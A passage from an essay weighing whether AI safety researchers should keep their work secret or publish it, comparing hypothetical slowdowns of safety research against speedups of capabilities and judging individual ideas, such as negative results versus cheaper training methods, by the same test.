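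The assumption that secrecy halves the speed of safety research is also an illustration, and nobody has measured the real effect. Supporters of secrecy could argue for a much smaller slowdown, because they think alignment depends on long chains of reasoning, which a researcher might complete without seeing many other people's results. If secrecy slowed safety research by only 5% while publication sped up capabilities by 10%, secrecy would be better.

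For early-stage research, 5% is probably too low. Teams that kept their work secret would duplicate one another's trials, as in the earlier example of ten teams. Rough ideas also often need help from people their authors don't know, as debate did. Sharing only with trusted colleagues would avoid some duplication, but newcomers and researchers in other fields would still miss the ideas.

The same test can apply to individual ideas instead of the whole field. A report that a safety method doesn't work will usually save other safety researchers time and do little to advance capabilities, so its author has a strong reason to publish. A researcher who finds a much cheaper way to train models has more reason to show it privately to a few safety researchers first and ask who would benefit most.
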